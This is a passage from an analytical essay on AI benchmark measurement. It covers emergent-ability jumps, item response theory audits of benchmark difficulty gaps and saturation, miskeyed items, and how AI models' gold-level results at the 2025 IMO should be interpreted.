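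Not every sudden rise turned into steady growth. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must infer an unusual rule from four examples, with 20 questions per task. On five, performance accelerated beyond what their formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so the curves were incomplete. Under their assumptions, the need for several correct steps in a row cannot explain this acceleration. They proved that if each step follows the formula, performance on the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the slowest-improving steps eventually limit it. They suggest that several mechanisms inside the model compete to solve the task, but they tested this idea only by fitting a curve to the same results.

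### Easy and hard items that cancel out

An average can also stay flat while performance on the items changes a lot. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Performance on the hardest questions fell as models grew, then recovered. Performance on the easiest questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, and then the average rose sharply.

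One hard question asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to favour an answer that would be right if the question left out the word "doesn't". A model that has learned the physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses. This cannot happen in the one-parameter model, where more ability always raises the chance of a correct answer.

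The pattern may partly come from the way Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They used the smaller models' results to measure difficulty, and then plotted trends for those same models. An "easy" question may therefore be one on which small models happened to lean towards the right option. Their example of an easy question is what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The correct answer is A, and the small models' average probabilities fall steadily from 44% for A to 9% for D, which could be a bias towards options near the top of the list. Sorting the questions by human results would be a useful check.

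Wu and Lo also used the two trends in smaller models to forecast the surge on MMLU, and did better than a standard S-shaped curve. But they found the point of take-off by inspecting the results and chose curve shapes to match the patterns they had seen, neither of which a forecaster could do in advance.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Wu and Lo's continuous score smoothed the jump on a set of questions in Persian, but MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic task still rose sharply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, after training more than 30 models. They compared test scores with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Scores improved from the start on eight of twelve datasets. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese,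 and school-level word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They repeated the analysis of the two exams with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and found the same turning point.

This is good evidence that the metric isn't the sole cause, but it isn't evidence of a leap, because scores climbed gradually after the turning point. Performance on RACE, a reading test that is multiple-choice like MMLU, improved throughout, which Du and colleagues attribute to RACE being easier. If the two tests draw on similar abilities, MMLU seems to lack questions easy enough to show the earlier progress. Partial credit can't reveal progress on questions a model doesn't understand at all, because the model still gives each of the four options a probability of about one in four.

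A test with smoother scoring can still be uninformative. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) analysed models' probabilities of answering correctly on HellaSwag and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The items in each benchmark had nearly the same difficulty, and both benchmarks gave little information at any level of ability.

Some jumps depend on luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers at random 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. The copies split into two clusters, one near 0% on MMLU and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The clusters remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. Copies of a model three times the size consistently scored around or above chance. A researcher who trained one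 model of each size could therefore see a jump because the smaller one landed in the lower cluster.

In this experiment, the lower cluster had mostly failed to learn how to give a multiple-choice answer. The jump was real, but it was in following the format, not in knowledge of the 57 subjects. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in small models trained to add numbers. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average over about 200 runs rose more gradually.

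More recent work also finds abrupt changes that don't depend on strict scoring. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched abruptly between ways of responding during training, even when the researchers measured probabilities, though results on ten common datasets stayed stable. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. These measures describe the text a model writes, so they don't show that it suddenly solved harder problems. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

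### Three causes of an apparent jump

A score can jump because the metric is all-or-nothing, because the test has a difficulty gap, or because the system's ability actually started to rise faster. Two experiments on the same systems can usually distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Give partial credit for the same answers | Add items of intermediate difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing metric | The jump flattens | The jump flattens |
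| Difficulty gap | The jump often remains | The jump flattens |
| Real acceleration | The jump remains | The jump remains, across several rungs at once |

Researchers have mostly run the easier experiment, which is to give partial credit. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter version. The tester fits a smooth score to the smaller models, predicts the size at which the all-or-nothing score should rise sharply, and compares the prediction with the observed jump. The paper would count a break in the smooth score as evidence of a real discontinuity. Du's results suggest that such a break isn't enough evidence, since a difficulty gap can also leave a bend in a smooth score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking each level of difficulty separately and varying the prompts.

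Only new items of intermediate difficulty can show whether a jump in scores came from a gap in the test or from a real acceleration. If earlier systems score differently from one another on those items, they were already improving and the old test didn't measure the improvement. None of the experiments above adds such items to a real bimodal benchmark and retests the same systems. The closest are the arithmetic tests, where accuracy fell predictably as answers got longer, and the comparison of RACE with MMLU.

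The tester also needs enough models, because steady improvement can look like a jump when the models differ greatly in size. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. Where training takes little enough compute to repeat, several runs at each size will show whether the jump came from one lucky run.

A jump caused by the metric can still matter, both to people who need a task done and to people who fear that it will be. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people care about. I expect most testers to need both scores, since the success rate per step gives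 earlier warning and the rate of complete success shows how often the system can do the whole task.

### Simple averages and missing results

In the experiments so far, the systems being compared took the same tests, but published results are often incomplete because one developer reports a benchmark and another doesn't. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated how this affects rankings. Kang invented systems with known abilities and items with known difficulties, generated results from a two-parameter IRT model, and deleted some of the results. He then ranked the systems by their average score and by an IRT estimate. The last two columns below show how well each ranking matched the true order, where 1 is a perfect match.

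| Simulated setting | Results present | Range of difficulty | Simple average | IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmark | 100% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the three incomplete settings, Kang gave weak systems only easy items and strong systems mostly or only hard ones. His explanation is easy to check. With a discrimination of 1, a system of ability 2.0 scores 73% on items of difficulty 1.0, and a system of ability −0.5 gets the same score on items of difficulty −1.5.

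He then tested 150 combinations, varying the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulty from 0.5 to 5. The match for simple averages fell as low as 0.24 when the missing results depended on difficulty, but never below 0.77 when they were missing at random. IRT stayed at 0.993 or higher even when the missing results depended on difficulty. With complete data, simple averages ranked the systems well however widely the items differed in difficulty.

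Kang acknowledges that his design "intentionally favors methods capable of modeling item difficulty", since an IRT model generated the data that he then analysed with IRT. IRT would perform less well on real systems with uneven strengths. The simulation also doesn't test the effect of missing difficulty levels. Kang uses "difficulty gap" to mean the distance between the easiest and hardest items, whether or not there are items in between. The simulation does show that a simple average is unreliable when systems take different items.

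On real data, nobody knows the true order of the systems being tested. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 29 systems on part of Humanity's Last Exam, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.857 with the ranking by raw accuracy. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives an example of two systems that both scored 83.3% but received different ability estimates, which it attributes to one of them solving harder items. This could not happen in a one-parameter model, where equal totals on the same items always give equal ability estimates. A two-parameter model can separate such systems only by giving more weight to items with higher discrimination, so its ranking is only as trustworthy as the discrimination estimates.

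## Item-by-item audits of existing benchmarks

Kang knew the difficulty of every item in his simulation because he had set it. Anyone looking for gaps in a real benchmark first has to estimate item difficulties from models' results on it.

The widest survey of this kind, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, covers 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. They ran 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, on 21 of the benchmarks. To get a wide range of ability, they divided a public leaderboard into ten bands and drew one model from each, then added one more from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted every AMC and AIME problem 32 times, every item in the other mathematics benchmarks eight times and everything else four times. For the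 four agent benchmarks, they used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover 15 to 66 models with one attempt per item.

They fitted the one-parameter model, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice items, and rescaled the difficulties so that each benchmark's easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. They then calculated the mismatch with an even spread (the average distance the items would have to move to be evenly spaced, which is 0.25 for Test A), the largest gap between neighbouring items, and the sum of the five largest gaps.

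| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 | 0.109 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 | 0.137 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 | 0.137 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 | 0.137 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software faults) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.469 | 0.091 |
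| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 | 0.035 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, ordering five objects | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.332 | 0.024 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 | 0.030 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 | 0.002 |

The last column, which is not from the survey, gives the average largest gap if the same number of difficulties fell at random between the easiest and hardest items.

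Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap of at least a tenth of the scale, and ten are at least 0.10 away from an even spread. Only HumanEval is in both groups. The benchmarks with wide gaps are mostly small. The other nine uneven benchmarks each have more than 250 items, which bunch together but leave few wide gaps.

None of the 25 benchmarks has a gap nearly as wide as Test A's, which covers the whole scale. The widest, on AMC 2023, covers about a fifth of it. Real benchmarks of this type have patchy coverage rather than two separate clusters of items. But the survey doesn't include Humanity's Last Exam or other benchmarks whose designers kept only the items that leading models failed, and those are the most likely to have a cluster of very hard items far above the rest.

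Gap sizes also can't be compared across benchmarks, because Sun and colleagues rescaled difficulty separately for each benchmark to fit its own range. Even AMC 2023's gap may be fairly harmless under the one-parameter item response model. If that benchmark spans ten logits, a model in the middle of the gap is 1.1 logits from the items on either side, and each still gives three-quarters as much information as an item matched exactly to the model's ability.

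### Gaps that chance would leave

The five largest gaps between AIME item difficulties cover about half the scale in all three years, which is nearly what chance would produce. If thirty difficulties were scattered at random, the largest gap would cover 0.14 of the scale on average, and the five largest together would cover 0.46. The examiners therefore don't seem to have left out any particular level of difficulty.

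A gap hides progress whether or not chance produced it, as Sun and colleagues argue, but its cause matters for choosing a remedy. If ninety items had random difficulties over the same range, the largest gap would average about 0.06, so pooling three years of AIME papers would help a good deal. Thirty evenly spaced items would do even better, with gaps of 0.03. A small benchmark can therefore cover the range well if its designers control the difficulties, and Sun and colleagues have filled some of the AIME gaps by rewriting existing problems.

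Chance can't explain HumanEval's largest gap, which covers 0.165 of the scale and is nearly five times as wide as random scatter would leave among 164 items. Part of the excess may come from how coarsely the survey measured difficulty. In the one-parameter model, when every tested model has the same number of attempts, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many attempts succeeded. Twelve models with four attempts each give 49 possible totals, so the 164 items share at most 49 positions. If all those positions were in use, most neighbours would probably be a few hundredths of the scale apart, well short of 0.165.

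Across the survey, the largest gap in item difficulty was typically 3.85 times as wide as Sun and colleagues found for random scatter. The ratio was highest for some of the biggest benchmarks. It reached 18.8 on ScienceQA, even though the largest gap there covers less than a twentieth of the difficulty scale. A high ratio is evidence that the difficulties are not evenly scattered, but the gap may still be too narrow to matter.

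### Does an uneven spread change rankings?

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of evening out item difficulty on eight mathematics benchmarks. They removed items from one benchmark until the remaining difficulties were more evenly spread, ranked 12 models by their scores on the remaining items, and compared the result with a ranking based on the other seven benchmarks. On average, the rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Removing the same number of items at random left it almost unchanged, at 0.895.

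Most of the improvement came from Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The average for the other seven benchmarks rose only from 0.932 to 0.950, which for 12 models is equivalent to two or three pairs of adjacent models swapping ranks. Unevenness apparently distorted the ranking badly on Minerva-Math, but most of these benchmarks ranked the models well without correction. The 12 models also differ enormously in ability, and an uneven benchmark would be less reliable at ranking several leading models that are nearly equal.

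### Benchmarks without enough hard items

Zhou and colleagues put models and items on a common scale, which let them look for a shortage of hard items that Sun and colleagues' measures can't reveal. They analysed results from 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Zhou and colleagues concluded that even the hardest questions were far below the level of the leading models of the time.

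That conclusion probably goes too far. In the one-parameter model, systems that far above the hardest items would have solved nearly everything, yet Zhou and colleagues also report that GPQA Diamond, TheoremQA (university-level science and mathematics) and Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) still challenged many models. Their fourth parameter, feasibility, could explain the contradiction. When strong models fail a very hard item, the fit can lower the item's maximum chance of success instead of raising its difficulty, so the item may look moderately easy but flawed.

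The choice of models adds to the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues used eight strong models and four much weaker ones, with two to seven billion parameters. If the strong models all solve an item and the weak ones all fail it, its difficulty could be almost anywhere between the two groups. Estimating its difficulty more precisely requires models of intermediate ability.

Zhou and colleagues checked their difficulty estimates by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the items. The estimates from 30% of the items had a correlation of 0.90 with the originals, and those from 70% had a correlation of 0.95. They call this stable, but the correlation for 50% of the items was only 0.74. If the method were stable, the correlation shouldn't have fallen so much when the subset grew from 30% to 50%.

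Their broader finding, that many benchmarks had become too easy for the best models, doesn't depend on these estimates. The raw results show that high-performing models readily solve many items in MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-C (another multiple-choice science test).

### What slows saturation

Akhtar and colleagues, who classed 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated, also tested several popular ideas about which design choices keep a benchmark useful for longer. Their study can't locate gaps in difficulty between items.

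Most of these ideas failed. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or other fixed answers, and generating items from templates made no clear difference. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test items private had no visible effect, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private, too few to rule out a benefit.

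Benchmarks with items written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that lasted. One plausible reason is that experts can write harder items than crowdworkers, but the study didn't measure item difficulty, so it can't separate this from other advantages of expert work.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though the effect of age was modest. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own.

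The effect of size is partly built into the index. Akhtar and colleagues divide the difference between the first and fifth scores by an estimate of the random error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Suppose the top five models score between 85% and 90%. The index is 0.89 (high saturation) if the benchmark has 100 items and 0.32 (barely moderate) if it has 10,000. The lower index is reasonable because a larger test measures a five-point difference more precisely, but it doesn't show that adding items keeps the best models from reaching the ceiling, and adding a thousand easy questions would not.

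The count of 29 also depends on the index's settings. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how strongly the index responds to test size, only 18% to 23% of the benchmarks stayed in their original category, out of five. The order from least to most saturated changed much less. Their results are therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting exactly how many are saturated.

### Whether item response theory suits AI data

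Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) for exams in which many people answer a limited number of questions, but a benchmark often has thousands of items and results from only a dozen models. Those models may also fall into clusters, because many are versions of one another or come from the same generation.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how much this matters by simulating results under 18,000 conditions. They compared four estimation methods using known item properties and model abilities, which they based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. The four methods included the type of neural network that Zhou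 and colleagues used with a small and clustered set of models. Sun and colleagues used a slower classical method and a simpler IRT model, which avoids some of these problems, but they too had few models, only 12 for most benchmarks.

Items may also favour particular models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. One task, Web of Lies, has 250 yes-or-no questions. BgGPT got all 122 questions right where the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong where it was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. They scored 49% and 51% without getting any of the same questions right, as if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No". The order of difficulty that IRT estimates from the whole group is therefore meaningless for these two models.

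Less extreme cases are common enough to affect rankings. A small Phi model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on a tendency to do better when particular answers were correct. Removing this effect moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

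These adjusted rankings aren't necessarily better. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models by the letters they chose and again by the full text of the answers. The adjustment lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. The study is strong evidence that models with equal total scores can have very different patterns of success, but it doesn't provide a reliable correction.

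A benchmark may also measure more than one ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that an IRT model with a single ability per system can't detect whether that ability is a blend of several. The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) allows for several abilities. Its developers fitted it to results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. They found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety.

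Six of the 16 benchmarks were meant to test reasoning, and scores on all six correlated with reasoning ability, from 0.67 for MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, to 0.97 for MMLU-Pro. Among the safety benchmarks, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning but hardly at all with safety, because some of its questions are hard to follow. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, mostly measured safety, but its copyright questions did not.

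When items depend on different abilities, they have no single order of difficulty. A cautious but weak model may find a harmful request easy to handle and a puzzle hard, while a capable but careless model may find the opposite. A safety benchmark would therefore need a separate set of items, graded by difficulty, for each ability. This is less of a problem for the benchmarks in Sun and colleagues' survey, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Sun and colleagues tried IRT models with two and three abilities on 15 of the smaller benchmarks, but most of the fits didn't produce stable estimates. Their data were too thin for such models, so it is still unclear how many abilities the benchmarks measure.

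BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers its developers had held back, compared with 70% for a method that used only a model's average benchmark score. Ai2's announcement does not compare BenchMIRT with a single-ability IRT model, so the gain may come from knowing which items are hard rather than from the second ability. The results are also limited to models from March 2025 or earlier, and a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

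### Wrong answers that look like hard items

A faulty answer key can distort a difficulty scale more than any of these problems. Models that answer correctly lose the point, so the one-parameter model gives the item a very high difficulty estimate.

Suppose a benchmark's genuine items run from 0 to 1 in difficulty, with a gap of 0.12 between two of them, and a miskeyed item lands at 1.2. Rescaling all the items to run from 0 to 1 shrinks the genuine gap to 0.10, which could hide it, and creates a false gap of 0.17 at the top.

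Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to pick out many faulty items. Stronger models do better than weaker ones on items that are merely hard, but often do worse on items whose answer key is wrong, because they agree on an answer that the key doesn't accept. Land and Bikel looked for this reversed pattern in the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged 874 items, about one in 22 of those they analysed. A separate check, in which GPT-5.4 weighed the judgments of several strong models, classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or as having no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

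Their method needs models strong enough to reveal the reversal, and it works best when each item has a fixed set of answers. Programming benchmarks have a similar fault that is harder to spot. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests, including some that rejected correct solutions. Models' scores could therefore stop rising while the models were still getting better at programming.

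### Which findings hold up

The order of the items by difficulty is more trustworthy than the distances between them. Sun and colleagues re-estimated the difficulties in the 21 benchmarks they had run themselves, leaving out one model at a time. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated versions of the same benchmarks and found that difficulty was the most consistent IRT parameter. The one-parameter IRT model was the most reliable for choosing subsets of items that preserved the ranking of the models tested. An auditor can therefore usually tell which of two items is harder, even with a modest number of models.

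The width of a gap is less certain, because it depends on just two items. Sun and colleagues put the standard deviation of their largest-gap estimates at between 0.017 and 0.041. Three of the eight gaps that reached 0.10 were below 0.13, and a few other benchmarks fell just short of 0.10, so a repeat of the survey could easily find six or ten benchmarks with gaps that large instead of eight.

The result for AIME is still solid. Its difficulty estimates are based on 32 attempts per model, and models did worse on the easier of two problems in only 9% to 12% of comparisons. Even if the exact gaps are wrong, thirty problems that nobody deliberately spaced by difficulty will almost certainly leave large parts of the scale empty.

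The evidence that larger benchmarks have wide gaps is weaker. Sun and colleagues give two examples, HumanEval and the five-object ordering task from BIG-Bench Hard. On the ordering task, models did worse on the easier of two items in 29% of comparisons, just under their 30% limit. A difficulty scale with so many reversals is a weak basis for measuring a gap. HumanEval is the better example because it had reversals in about 21% of comparisons and its estimates changed little when a model was left out. Anyone relying on its gap should still read the items on either side, in case one is faulty.

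Findings about the hardest items are the least certain. The low ceiling that Zhou and colleagues found may be partly a product of their feasibility parameter, and in Sun and colleagues' survey the top of each scale depends on a few items that hardly any of the 12 models solved. Adding more models helps only if some of them can solve those items. Land and Bikel used 114 models and still had to set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model chose the same answer. Most were ones that all the models got right. The difficulty of the rest, which they all got wrong, could not be measured.

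## Mathematics competitions and the 2025 Olympiad

Mathematics competitions provide some evidence of how hard a problem is even if nobody solves it, because experts judge each problem's difficulty before the contest.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for school students. Each country sends up to six, who get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days. Graders give each solution between 0 and 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. In a preview of the 2025 contest for the research organisation Epoch AI (2025), Greg Burnham writes that each day typically has one easy problem (usually 1 or 4), one medium problem (2 or 5) and one hard problem (3 or 6). In 2024, most contestants solved the easy problems, about a third got full marks on each medium one, and very few solved either hard one.

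A committee draws up a shortlist of problems and ranks them by difficulty within each subject. A jury of team leaders then tries the problems and votes on which six to use and where to put them.

The United States uses a series of increasingly difficult contests. Students first take the AMC, a multiple-choice paper. The best go on to the AIME, which has fifteen questions with whole-number answers, and the best of those to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems that require proofs. Because of this selection, students rarely sit a paper that is far too hard for them. The series as a whole therefore covers many levels of difficulty, even if single papers have wide gaps, as Sun and colleagues found in the AIME.

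Researchers lose this benefit when they take one paper out of the sequence and use it as a benchmark. Using the whole sequence only partly solves this, because the format changes along with the difficulty. Burnham notes that developers had trained language models mostly on problems with short answers, and that models were much worse at proofs. A model's drop in score between the AIME and the USAMO could therefore come from the harder problems or from the change in format.

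### Chen's hardness scale

The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" are too coarse to show a gap in difficulty. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Evan Chen (2025), who coaches the US team, rates problems from the IMO and several American contests on a finer scale, in steps of 5.

| Rating | Chen's label | What it means at the IMO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very easy | The easiest problem that meets the contest's standard |
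| 15 | Somewhat easy | Students from the top ten countries should solve it comfortably |
| 25 | Medium | Members of the top teams could have difficulty |
| 35 | Tough | The hardest problem that should appear as number 2 or 5 |
| 40 | Hard | No country should get full marks from its whole team |
| 45 | Super hard | Usually only a handful of students solve it |
| 50 | Brutal | Fewer than about five students solve it |

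Ratings of 55 and 60 are for problems unsuitable for a timed exam. Chen would not give a rating to a result as deep as Fermat's Last Theorem, so the scale stops well short of research mathematics.

The ratings are one person's opinion, and Chen ends his explanation of them with "These ratings are a whole lot of nonsense. Don't take them seriously." He rates problems with a well-trained student in mind and raises the rating if the details are easy to get wrong. He also looks at contestants' scores but doesn't always follow them. At IMO 2017, the average score was 2.304 out of 7 on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3, yet Chen gave both a 40. He thinks generous marking inflated the first average. Problem 2 also took so much time that few students seriously attempted problem 3, which many of his own students solved when he gave it to them separately.

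A simple item response model would go wrong here because the results on the two problems are not independent. Contestants who spend three hours on one problem have less time for the next. Chen's judgement can correct for this, but his ratings are more useful for ordering problems than for measuring how far apart they are. The distance from 45 to 50 on his scale may be much larger than the distance from 5 to 10.

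### The gap in the 2025 paper

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five problems of that year's IMO and failed the sixth. Both scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) had its solutions graded by IMO coordinators, while OpenAI hired its own judges.

The table compares this result with the one from 2024, when Google entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem.

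| Problem | Rating in 2024 | Google's 2024 systems | Rating in 2025 | OpenAI's and Google's 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | 25 | Solved | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | 45 | Failed | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | 10 | Solved | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | 35 | Failed | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | 40 | Solved | 50 | Failed |

The 2024 systems scored 28 points, seven fewer than the 2025 models, but their result showed more about their limits. They solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty and failed problems rated 35 and 45. Both failures were in combinatorics, which often depends more on original ideas than on background knowledge. The 2025 models solved every problem rated up to 25 and failed the one rated 50, but the exam had no problems between those ratings.

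Chen's ratings go back to 2000, and no paper from 2000 to 2024 has a wider gap than the 2025 paper. The 2009 and 2011 papers have equally wide gaps, with no problem rated between 15 and 40. But 2009 had two problems rated 40 or higher and 2011 had three, while the 2025 paper had only one problem above its gap. It is rated 50, a rating shared by only two earlier IMO problems since 2000.

The gap seems to have arisen because the jury misjudged how hard problem 3 was. Chen, who helped to grade the problem in 2025, writes in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that he started it at five in the morning and had a full solution by six. He normally considers himself lucky to solve a problem meant for that position within four and a half hours. Contestants also found it easy, and by average score it was by far the easiest problem 3 or 6 since 2000, according to a blog analysis quoted in ilreb's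 discussion thread *Maxproof* (2026).

### Burnham's argument

Three weeks after the contest, Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals revealed little about progress. He wrote that the results, taken at face value, put AI's mathematical ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal". The first five problems required little that AI systems had not already done, and failing the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

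His evidence that AI had already reached this level included Google's announcement in May 2025 that Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. That is harder than any of the five problems the new models solved in July. AlphaProof had also solved a problem rated 40 the year before, although its proof was a long, tedious case-by-case analysis.

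The third piece of evidence was a test of public models on the 2025 problems by *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs models on new competition papers before the solutions can get into their training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. In its better attempts it solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. According to MathArena, fixing fairly minor logical errors could soon improve such scores a good deal. The model had already chosen each of its four attempts at a problem from 32 answers by comparing them in a knock-out tournament, so Burnham suspected that extra computation accounted for much of the remaining gap to gold.

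He also read the proofs. Problems 3, 4 and 5 had straightforward solutions, and the models used the same approach as people do. For problem 3, about a function that satisfies a divisibility condition, it is enough to substitute prime numbers into the condition and work out what follows. Problem 6 asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. A contestant must find an arrangement that uses far fewer tiles than the natural guess of 4,048, and prove that no arrangement uses fewer still. No language model found the right number.

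Burnham's main conclusion was that the contest could not show how far the new models' ability extended beyond medium problems. This is hard to dispute, and Chen reached the same conclusion independently. He wrote that the contest had an "unusually large chasm in difficulty" before problem 6, and that he would have liked to see how the models did on problems in between.

Older problems would have been a poor substitute because their solutions were already online. Burnham did try one from inside the gap, problem 5 from 2024, and the public version of Deep Think failed all six attempts. But that was not the version that won gold, and a model that solves the problem 39% of the time would still fail six attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

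### The case for a large advance

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote that the result might come to look like a "moon-landing moment for AI". Marcus and Davis (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called that comparison preposterous but described the performance as "awfully impressive". They pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged only 13 points in MathArena's test and that no other public model had averaged more than 7. The exam separated the new models from the public ones by at least 22 points, even though it did not show the new models' upper limit.

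The strongest reason to see a large advance is the change in how AI systems solved the problems, rather than how hard the problems were. AlphaProof could only do mathematics, needed people to translate the problems into its formal language, and took days to solve them. A year later, OpenAI described its entry as a general reasoning model that wrote ordinary prose proofs, without tools, in the time that contestants get. Burnham's comparison with the problem that AlphaProof solved shows that *some* AI system had already solved a problem rated above 25. It doesn't show that a general language model could do so reliably, and neither does the Deep Think result from May, which covered a single problem.

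Burnham's forecast also suggests that the result was less routine than he later made it sound. Before the contest, he expected the best language model to solve about three problems. He gave only a 5% chance that a model would solve problem 3 or 6, or produce a qualitatively creative solution, and the models did solve problem 3. He can fairly reply that he had expected problem 3 to be hard and the jury chose a medium one, but he had not expected a model to solve five problems either.

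He conceded that the models had made real progress in reliability. They could submit only one proof per problem, and none of the five had logical gaps. This reliability matters because computers cannot easily check proofs written in ordinary language, or much other work that experts can judge only by reading it.

In the one-parameter model, a system that solves the same problems more reliably has higher ability. If the five problems were equally hard, a system with an even chance of solving them all would need to succeed about 87% of the time on each. This puts its ability 1.9 logits above the problems' difficulty, and so closer to the difficulty levels in the gap. Solving all five in one contest is therefore some evidence that the models could have solved harder problems, but it is weak evidence, because a system with only a 55% chance on each problem would also solve all five about one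 time in twenty. Burnham's view makes more sense if training removed careless errors on familiar types of problem without helping on problems that need a new idea.

### Problem 1 and the order of difficulty

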